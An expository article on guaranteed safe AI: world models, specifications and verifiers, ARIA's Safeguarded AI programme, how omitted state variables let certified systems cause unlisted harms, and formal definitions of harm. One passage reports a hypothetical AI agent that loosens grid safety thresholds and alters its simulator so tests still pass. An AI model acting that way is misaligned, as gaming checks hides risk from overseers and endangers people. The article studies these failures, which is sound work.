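# How world models and harm categories decide which harms a verified AI system can register

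## World models, safety specifications and verifiers

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined it in a May 2024 paper. Most AI safety work consists of testing, in which developers and outside testers look for inputs that make a system misbehave and the developers fix the problems found. Nobody can test every input, or every situation a system will meet after release, so passing the tests doesn't establish an upper limit on the remaining risk. Makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors face a stricter standard, because they have to quantify the chance of failure beforehand. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should meet a similar standard.

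For example, when a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, the neural network that drives it might output a command to hold its speed. Under guaranteed safe AI, the car carries out that command only if it first passes a check with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of the possible states of the world and of how the system's actions change them. For the car, it might track speed, position, tyre grip and the distance to anyone on the road, and it predicts where everyone could be a second after the car brakes or fails to brake. Each quantity or fact that the model tracks is called a state variable. The safety specification is a formal statement, in terms of the world model, of which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require the probability that the car hits a person to be below one in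 a billion per trip. The verifier is the procedure that proves that the car's driving meets the specification in the world model, or that bounds the probability that it does. If the verifier succeeds, the car does what the network proposed; otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over and stops the car.

Under the 2024 paper's definition, the world model must describe the system's effects on the world, or at least those relevant to the safety specification. The specification must state mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier must supply a certificate that others can audit, showing that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model.

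These conditions depend on one another. The model must cover whatever bears on the specification, while the people who write the specification can use only the model's terms. Leaving a harm out of both breaks no condition, so the car's certificate would be valid even if nobody had ever thought of that harm. It therefore matters a good deal who writes the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that societies would ideally settle their risk criteria by collective deliberation, and it counts openness to democratic input among the approach's benefits.

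### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the 2024 paper expresses the components in symbols. Let S be the set of states that the world model distinguishes, and A the set of actions available to the AI system.

- A policy, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions. For each state in S it gives an action in A, or a probability for each action.
- A world model is a function M : S × A → P(Δ(S)). Here Δ(S) stands for all the probability distributions over states, and P for the sets one can form from them. Given a state and an action, M returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
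- A specification, φ, takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, written φ(π, M). One can read the number as the probability that the policy behaves acceptably in that model.
- A verifier takes π, M and φ and establishes the value of φ(π, M), or a bound on it.

The least familiar item is the set of distributions, since most models would have only one. A set lets modellers leave the odds unspecified when they do not know them. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from a person on the crossing, and the modellers know only that full braking slows it by between 5 and 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it is between 6.25 and 10 metres. The modellers have no data on how likely each value in that range is, so M returns one distribution for each value. If φ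 is the lowest probability of avoiding a collision across the whole set, φ equals 1, because the car stops in time in every case. If the person is only 9 metres away, φ drops to 0, because the car would hit them at the lowest decelerations. The verifier then has to withhold approval, even though the car would stop in time for most values in the range.

Guarantees vary in strength. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes a yes-or-no proof (two subsystems will never run at the same time) from a proved bound (there is at most a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15°C). A weaker proof shows only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran long enough. Defenders of the approach are therefore not promising zero risk in every case, though critics have often read them that way.

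### What a proof relative to a model covers

All of these guarantees hold relative to the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee, but only "given specified assumptions". According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof depends on the property to be proved, a model, assumptions and abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land on Mars.

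A proof can let people down in two ways here, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

The model may be wrong. If the road is icy and full braking takes off only 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance rises to 25 metres. The proof is still valid as mathematics, but the car hits the person 12 metres ahead. An article from the University of York describes an everyday version of this problem, in which engineers validate a car for certain weather and certain sensors, and then visibility drops or the road surface changes. Engineers can widen the range in the model until it covers every behaviour the real car can show, which specialists call a sound overapproximation. They can also add a runtime monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands over to the backup controller when the two diverge.

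The model may also omit a matter entirely. Suppose that the road is dry and every number in the model is right, but the car also films everyone who uses the crossing, which leads to the door of an addiction clinic. The model has variables for position, speed and grip, but none for who can later watch the film. The verifier therefore returns the same certificate whether the car's owner deletes the footage each night or sells it. Neither remedy for a false model helps much here. There is no variable whose range could be widened, and the monitor raises no alarm because it has no prediction about the footage to check.

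Unmodelled harm is harm that changes no state variable, or changes only variables that the specification does not mention. For example, modellers might include the car's horn because it warns pedestrians, but write a specification that covers only collisions. The car could then wake a whole street every night, and its certificate would still hold. Because the specification φ takes the policy as an input as well as the model, it can sometimes restrict the action itself. A rule such as "no horn after eleven" needs no variable for anyone's sleep, but somebody has to think of the rule, and the model must include the horn and the time.

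Whether somebody includes a harm in the world model depends partly on the list of harms they start from. A harm ontology is the set of harm categories in a model, standard or law, together with their definitions. Engineers who start from a road-safety standard will consider deaths, injuries and property damage, but probably not the clinic's patients.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build these components. The original plan dates from early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The aim was to show that the most capable AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verified "gatekeeper" like the car's. ARIA set aside £18 million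 of the money for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning.

That part never went ahead, because ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was to pay for would soon arrive by default in general-purpose models, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no team worth funding.

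ARIA then cut the programme again. It dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software steers physical processes such as a power grid, and turned its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency made the change because its original hypothesis had proved false. It had expected that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

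The revised programme thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, and the £18 million goes into tools for modelling and proof. The work ends in late 2027. The programme's purpose has narrowed from putting a world model between powerful AI and the public in general to producing proofs about particular systems.

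ARIA's stated aim still covers both cyber and cyber-physical systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The intended uses still include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, and Ammann's longer list of candidates includes healthcare triage and robots that work among people. For now, the new funding is for security. In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for three to six teams to build software with proved security properties, plus a separate team to attack the results in every eight-week cycle. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the call for builders as still open, on a rolling basis.

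Cybersecurity suits the method because the world to be modelled is small. ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that the ways of attacking a computer purely by "sending bits through wires" are bounded and could in principle be described completely. It keeps that world small by excluding deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It also cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so by these estimates more than half of the damage lies outside what the proofs would cover. The call warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attack paths, which is why ARIA wants the attacking team. But that team will look for ways to break in, so harms that involve no break-in fall outside its job.

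Progress on verifying AI systems themselves is slower. The 2025 Singapore survey concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research topic.

### Cheap proofs and the dispute over omissions

AI now produces many machine-checked proofs. Early in 2026, a general-purpose system converted a compression library to the proof language Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, as de Moura reported in *Lean* (2026). That summer, OpenAI released ten new results in mathematics and computer science with Lean versions, which Willison described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). As proofs become easier to produce, the value of a certificate increasingly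 depends on the choice of model and specification.

Ammann expects that the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. Those are also the parts where automation is weakest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal statements are mostly well formed but often fail to capture the original meaning. A verifier that works from such a translation can certify the wrong thing even if the proof is correct.

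*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections about the accuracy of world models, namely that models simplify, that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, and that physical processes are far harder to capture than software. A different criticism would apply even if every modelled quantity were exact. Whoever chooses the variables decides, before any proof begins, which harms can count against the system. If an injury has no variable, the system can be certified safe without accounting for the people who suffer it. Those people may be worse off than if there were no proof, since officials and courts are likely to give a proof more credit than a set of tests.

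Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. People can read a world model, object to a gap and add the missing variable, and the approach's proponents want workflows in which many people build and revise models together. Nobody can do that with the unstated priorities of a system trained and tested in private. This reply is strong when someone with the standing to raise an omission can see it, and when a variable can represent the missing harm. Critics doubt that either condition holds for the harms they care about most.

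## State variables and the effects of leaving one out

A full description of a valley with a hydroelectric dam would include every rock, the fish in the water and the people on the shore. The software that runs the dam uses a much shorter list of variables, perhaps the water level, the rate at which rivers flow in and the position of the gates. An abstraction is a mapping from full states of the world to the coarser states of a model. It usually maps many different situations in the valley to the same model state.

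Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider some incompleteness inevitable whether people write the model by hand or a machine learns it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who defined guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also accept this, and say that a world model needs just enough detail to express the safety specifications people are interested in. A coarser model can even make a specification easier to write and a proof easier to find, though it is less accurate. The level of detail therefore depends on what people are concerned about, and if nobody is concerned about the gravestones, the modellers have no reason to include them.

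### Why some situations always get the same verdict

Let W be the set of full world states and S, as before, the set of model states. An abstraction is a function α : W → S.

A specification written over the model gives a verdict ψ(s) for each model state s, so its verdict on a world state w is ψ(α(w)). If another world state w′ maps to the same model state, so that α(w) = α(w′), then w and w′ get the same verdict. This is true for any ψ, so it holds for every specification that could be written in the model's terms.

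Many specifications, such as "the water never stays above 100 metres for more than a day", concern a course of events. If two histories have matching model states at every step, a rule about sequences of model states has the same result for both. Rules about probabilities can't distinguish the histories either, because the probabilities apply to those same sequences. Rules that also mention the controller's actions can distinguish them only if the actions differ.

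The argument also works in reverse, which gives a test for whether a model can express a particular harm. It can do so exactly when, for each model state, the harm has occurred in either all or none of the world states that share it. ψ(s) can then take the value common to those world states. If the harm has occurred in one of them but not another, any ψ gives the wrong value for one of the two. To show that a model cannot express a harm, it is therefore enough to find two situations that differ in whether the harm has occurred but are the same in everything the model tracks.

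For the lake, such a pair could be two valleys where the water stands at 99 metres. In one, it covers a burial ground at 97 metres, and in the other, it covers a bare hillside. The level, inflow and gates are the same in both, so every specification written over those variables is satisfied in both or in neither.

### Three kinds of omission

A harm can drop out of a verified system in three ways, which call for different repairs.

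- The model may have no variable for it. Before the lake rises, the dam's owner might ask the families and move the graves with their consent, or might tell nobody. The water follows the same course either way, so no rule about water can separate the two cases. Somebody has to add a variable.
- The variable may be too coarse. If the model records only whether the water is above or below 100 metres, then 96 metres and 99 metres are the same state. The repair is a finer scale.
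- The variable may exist in enough detail while the specification never mentions it. The model might track how fast the water falls, because the turbines depend on it, although no rule limits the rate. A sudden drop could then strand fish on the banks without affecting the certificate. One more line in the specification would deal with this, and the model could stay as it is.

Missing variables are common because engineers build models around tasks. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a machine that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. According to the paper, a model may include only the features related to the machine's task, and the damage may then depend on history that the model's current state leaves out. For example, the box's current position doesn't show whether it crossed the rug on the way.

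The verifier issues a valid certificate in all three cases of omission. Nothing in the certificate shows that the system needs a repair, or which repair it needs.

### The reservoir and the burial ground

Suppose the dam's controller may hold the lake at any level up to 100 metres. The burial ground lies at 97 metres, on a slope that the engineers' survey lists as rough grazing. The specification also requires the probability that water spills over the dam to stay below one in 10,000 per year. The controller compares two plans and chooses the one that yields more energy, as long as that plan passes the verifier.

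| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Water level | 96 m | 99 m |
| Drop to the turbines, at 58.5 m | 37.5 m | 40.5 m |
| Energy per year | 50 GWh | 54 GWh |
| Proved upper bound on yearly flood risk | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Verifier's result | Pass | Pass |
| Burial ground (not in the model) | 1 m above the water | 2 m under water |

The energy from a given volume of water is proportional to how far it falls. The water falls 8% further under plan B, so plan B yields 8% more energy, an extra 4 GWh. Both plans meet the flood-risk limit, so the verifier approves both. The controller picks plan B because it yields more energy, and this puts the burial ground under two metres of water.

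The water level forecasts and the bound on flood risk are correct and the certificate is valid, so there is no error of the kind that engineers usually look for. The last row of the table does not affect the choice because no part of the system computes it.

In this valley, engineers could express the harm without a new variable, because the model tracks the water level and the burial ground is under water exactly when the level is above 97 metres. A limit of 97 metres, if the families could get it adopted, would rule out plan B, and the controller would choose plan A. But someone who knows about the graves has to supply the number, because nothing in the model distinguishes 97 metres from 96 or 98.

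The limit would also be only a proxy for what the families care about. If they later agreed to move the graves, it would keep wasting 4 GWh a year. If the only path to the burial ground ran along the shore at 95 metres, plan A would cut it off, and the families could no longer visit even though the controller complied with the limit.

### What sound overapproximation can cover

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have a good answer to the complaint that models are inexact, which is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a sound overapproximation wherever one is feasible.

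The method works for the dam as it did for the car's braking. If hydrologists are certain that no storm can raise the lake by more than 0.8 metres, the verifier can prove that plan B keeps the water below 100 metres without anyone estimating the odds of a storm.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. Since nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, the model can contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. They also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a specification that the verifier has proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 100, that bound is about 90%.

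These methods deal well with uncertainty about variables in the model, but they cannot reveal that a variable is missing. Overapproximation only adds distributions over S. If the states in S do not include graves, the added distributions may cover more possible water levels, but they still omit graves. The 90% figure has the same limitation because it is the probability of meeting the specification as written.

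The formal definition of soundness also leaves this gap open. Dalrymple and colleagues call an abstraction sound, roughly, when the model allows a counterpart to everything the real system can do, so a model that tracks only the water could meet the definition.

Now suppose somebody does name the burial ground, but nobody knows how the dam affects it. The modellers add a variable g, which is either "intact" or "damaged", and the specification requires g to stay intact with a probability of at least 99%. To be cautious, the modellers leave g free, so that after any action the model allows either value with any probability. For every policy, the set of distributions then includes one in which the burial ground is certain to be damaged, so the lowest probability that g stays intact is 0. The verifier therefore rejects every plan, including plan A, plan B and one that leaves the lake empty.

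To prove anything, the modellers need to restrict what can damage the graves in the model, for example by stating that g changes only when the water rises above 97 metres. To do that, they have to know the site and decide what counts as damage, and caution is no substitute for either. Still, a free variable has an advantage over a missing one, because people will ask why every plan fails, while a certificate issued without the variable looks like any other.

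A more detailed model would only move the problem to the specification. The most ambitious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss are formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Such a model might include the stones and soil of the burial ground, but the specification would still have to mark them as something to protect. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to people, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

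Measuring the quality of an abstraction doesn't solve the problem of omitted variables either. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes metrics that bound how far two states differ in their rewards and in the probabilities of what happens next. Delgrange wants AI agents to keep estimating the error of their abstractions while they work. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, although forklifts that it has never encountered use the route. Better error estimates help there because collisions already count against the robot and the verifier can mark the route as uncertified. For the dam, suppose that the reward is energy and the states record only water. The flooded burial ground and the flooded hillside then have the same rewards and the same predicted futures, so the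 distance between them is zero and the metrics show no error in the abstraction.

### Why an omitted value tends to lose

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, an optimising system will make unlisted matters worse, rather than leave them alone or affect them at random.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring an attribute that people value. They make the following assumptions:

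- People's utility, U(s), is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes share limited resources. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's objective covers only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. It is continuous and rises with every attribute on its list.
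- The machine changes the world gradually, and its score eventually reaches, or comes as close as one likes to, the highest value that the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the machine could lower it slightly, freeing some of the shared resource to spend on a listed attribute. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the old one can't have been the final state.

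Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. For a numerical example, suppose the listed attributes start at 1 each and the unlisted ones at 7 each, no attribute can fall below 0, and the system raises the two listed attributes equally.

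| Stage | Each listed attribute | Each unlisted attribute | Machine's score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises at every stage. Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement start low, and small gains in each outweigh what is sacrificed for them. Utility then falls and ends below where it started. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would conclude that it was working.

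The loss in this case is modest because the unlisted attributes can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually bring people down to it if the minimum of an unlisted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective and a way of pursuing it that keeps returning people to an acceptable level of utility.

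A case with two attributes shows how much people's loss depends on the minimum value of the unlisted one. Let x be listed and y unlisted, let utility be x + y, and let the constraint be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Both start at 0, and x can't exceed about 0.69. If y can fall to −5, the machine lowers it that far to maximize x, and utility ends at −4.3. If y can fall to −10, utility ends at −9.3. Lowering the minimum from −5 to −10 barely increases the machine's gain but more than doubles people's loss.

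The theorems are about an objective that a machine keeps trying to increase, whereas a verified system has to meet a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with unbounded scores, so a system can satisfy one completely and then gain nothing further from it. Once the dam meets its flood-risk limit, for example, that limit gives the system no further reason to harm the burial ground.

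The pressure comes from the energy target. People build verified AI systems to do useful work, so most will pursue some goal within the limits of the specification, and the theorems apply to whatever choices those limits leave open. If the controller could choose any level instead of one of two plans, it would choose 100 metres, which yields about 55.3 GWh, provided that the flood-risk bound still held. The reservoir doesn't fit the theorems exactly, because a burial ground floods at a threshold instead of declining smoothly as the yield rises. But storing more water still conflicts with keeping the graves dry, because the water and the graves would occupy the same piece of hillside.

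People often work under incomplete instructions and usually avoid harms such as flooding a cemetery. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains why by analogy with economics, where no contract covers every circumstance. According to the paper, human agents naturally take into account the costs of doing things that their community regards as wrong. A dam operator who grew up in the valley would probably refuse to flood its graves for 8% more power, whatever the contract said. The paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same, and that researchers should treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem instead of a sign of poor engineering. Until such tools work, leaving something out of a machine's instructions is more dangerous than leaving it out of a person's.

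Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can gain if the machine holds unlisted attributes constant, or if people revise its objective often enough. Both remedies have difficulties, which later sections discuss.

### Later results on incomplete objectives

Competition for resources is an assumption in the 2021 model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They ask how much information about their values designers would have to supply before a very capable system could safely optimise a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They prove a lower bound on the number of bits:

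bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one specific outcome if it tries. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable result and the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits.

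The calculation divides by p because the system may be unable to bring about the first safe outcome a designer describes, so the designer has to describe others. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher than those in this small calculation. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a sufficient list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

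Marklund and colleagues give an illustration similar to the reservoir example. An AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

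The bound depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. Under it, learning that flooding one burial ground is wrong would teach a system nothing about the burial ground in the next valley. Human values are much more regular than that, so the true requirement could be far smaller. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. The requirement stays large if a system can reach a whole group about as rarely as it can reach a single outcome, but they assume this condition holds and haven't measured it in any real system.

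Their paper also contains a more encouraging theorem. However few bits the designers supply, there is an objective that leaves people better off than before, as long as the system optimises it only weakly. The theorem requires the mild condition that some uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. In the recommendation example, utility likewise rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. A controller that chooses between two plans supplied by an engineer is much less likely to find a harmful loophole than one that searches millions of plans. Verification could weaken this protection in practice if an operator takes a certificate as evidence that a more powerful optimiser is safe to run.

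In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study when an imperfect score remains a good guide. They write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. When the score ignores a harm, ξ includes the amount by which this overstates a plan's value. They prove that the result of optimising M depends critically on how often extreme discrepancies occur. If these are fairly common (a heavy tail), pushing the score up can become useless or even harmful for the goal.

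Their analysis treats the goal G and the discrepancy ξ as independent, which is often unrealistic for omitted harms. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their "benign" case, G and ξ follow normal distributions and G varies more than ξ. As people select for ever higher scores, the correlation between score and goal fades, but the goal keeps improving. For example, if G and ξ are independent and have variances of 3 and 1, each extra point of score raises G by about three quarters of a point on average. They also construct a case with a heavy tail in which large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal, and selecting for higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum.

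Dependence between the error and the true value can make selecting for high scores ineffective even without heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is exactly right when the true value is more than one unit from the mean, and otherwise contains a random error with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outcomes near the mean that have large positive errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes tends to 0, which is the average without any selection.

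These results partly support the hope that omissions are neutral. If a missing harm is small and unrelated to the score, optimising the score can still do good overall. The burial ground doesn't fit this case, because the water that produces the extra energy also covers the graves. Even an overall improvement can leave the families worse off, because G adds everyone's interests together. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that people in real settings can observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy. It's therefore hard to see how anyone could establish that a harm nobody has listed is small and unrelated to the score.

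### When an omission does no damage

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the danger of leaving out a variable depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A model can leave out many variables without being dangerous. The dam's model, for example, omits the colour of the control room and the birthdays of the staff, and these omissions harm no one. An incomplete score may rank every plan just as a complete one would.

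They propose a more useful test than completeness. It checks whether any of the highest-scoring plans would be unacceptable by the standards people actually hold. At the reservoir, plan B has the highest score and floods the graves, so the omission matters. It would be harmless if the burial ground lay at 102 metres, if the controller had no permission to go above 96 metres, or if the turbines were so much less efficient at the higher level that plan A earned more. The test identifies a possible defect, but harm may not follow, because permissions or other safeguards may still stop the plan. Applying the test requires knowing about the graves, so it works best for checking a suspected omission.

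An unlisted value can also be safe because protecting a listed one happens to protect it too. Suppose the company owned an electrical substation at 96.5 metres, and the specification forbade damage to property. That rule would exclude plan B, so the graves, half a metre higher, would stay dry even though nobody had thought of them. Much everyday protection works this way; for example, a speed limit meant to prevent deaths also makes the street quieter.

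Critics of guaranteed safe AI often give this too little weight, because a few well-chosen limits can protect many things that nobody has named. But the protection lasts only while the two values remain linked. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm reliably in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. If the company moved its substation further up the hill, it would gain 4 GWh a year without damaging any listed property. The verifier would then approve plan B, which would flood the graves.

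## Formal definitions of harm

A specification could forbid harm in general instead of listing floods, collisions and injuries one by one. An appendix to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues sketches a formal definition of harm for this purpose. A definition that covered all harm would remove the need to think of the burial ground in advance. But every formal definition of harm needs inputs, and whoever supplies them decides much of what the definition covers.

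Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to question patients, choose a drug and dispense it. A woman arrives with a kidney infection. The system asks about her incontinence over a loudspeaker in a full waiting room, and she has to answer in front of her neighbours. It then gives her the right antibiotic, and she recovers completely. The system could have put the same questions on a private screen. The questioning humiliated her, and most people would say it harmed her.

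Dalrymple and colleagues outline a medical diagnosis agent whose world model covers the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. A model that followed this outline would have no variable for who is listening to the agent.

### Causal models

The appendix follows *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), which defines harm using causal models. In a causal model, outside factors fix the values of some variables, and equations determine the rest. For the clinic, D could record whether the patient gets the antibiotic and R whether she recovers, with the equation R = D. To find out what would have happened otherwise, modellers set a variable by hand, ignore its usual equation and recalculate everything that depends on it. Setting D to 0 makes R equal 0, so without the drug she would have stayed ill.

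The simplest test of causation is whether the result would have happened without the event. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same result. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died either way, so by the simple test the heart attack didn't kill him. Beckers and colleagues use a refined test, in which modellers can hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball didn't actually kill Batman. If modellers hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so by this test the heart attack caused his death. Dalrymple and colleagues use the simple test in their appendix, but note that the full definition is more complicated.

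### Harm as a shortfall from a default

Beckers and colleagues extend a causal model with an outcome variable O, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d. An event x that leads to outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions.

- H1: the outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- H2: there is an alternative event x′ and a better outcome o′, such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

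Because of the default, not every missed kindness counts as harm. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin is worse off than he might have been but is not harmed, because he had no reason to expect the clubs. Whether withholding a tip harms a waiter depends on the country. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving one, so withholding it is harmful. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, withholding it does no harm.

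Strict harm adds a third condition, H3, which requires that x′ would not have led to an outcome worse than o. For example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. In the manufacturer's model, the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. The car therefore harmed him, but not strictly. Bob says he would have avoided a crash if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

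Whether the clinic's patient counts as harmed also depends on such choices. Suppose the utility is 0 if the patient stays ill, 0.8 if the patient recovers after the humiliation, and 1 if the patient recovers in private. For simplicity, each model below has only two variables, the system's action and the outcome.

| Outcomes in the model | Actions in the model | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
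| Ill; recovered (utility 1) | Loudspeaker, screen, no treatment | 1 | No harm, because H1 fails |
| Ill; recovered but humiliated; recovered in privacy | Loudspeaker, no treatment | 1 | No harm, because H2 fails |
| Ill; recovered but humiliated; recovered in privacy | Loudspeaker, screen, no treatment | 0.8 | No harm, because H1 fails |
| Ill; recovered but humiliated; recovered in privacy | Loudspeaker, screen, no treatment | 1 | Strict harm |

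To get the last result, somebody has to include humiliation among the outcomes, give it a lower utility, include the screen among the actions and set the default above 0.8. The default of 0.8 is the most worrying entry because it is easy to defend. If the clinic has always used the loudspeaker, its managers might set the default at what patients there usually get, and routine humiliation would then never count as harm.

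Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it and consider this flexibility a strength, because a formal model makes the exact point of disagreement clear. But the patient's lawyer can contest an entry in the table only after seeing the model, which the clinic may have been using for years by then.

### Harm compared with a default action

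Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an action did. They compare the person's actual utility with the utility that a default action would have brought:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have led to. The sum runs over all such outcomes, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the maximum, cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero, so they don't cancel the harm in other cases.

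In their main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so outcome statistics can't distinguish them. If the default action is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the first treatment does no harm, because everyone who dies would have died without it. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the allergic patients would have survived without treatment.

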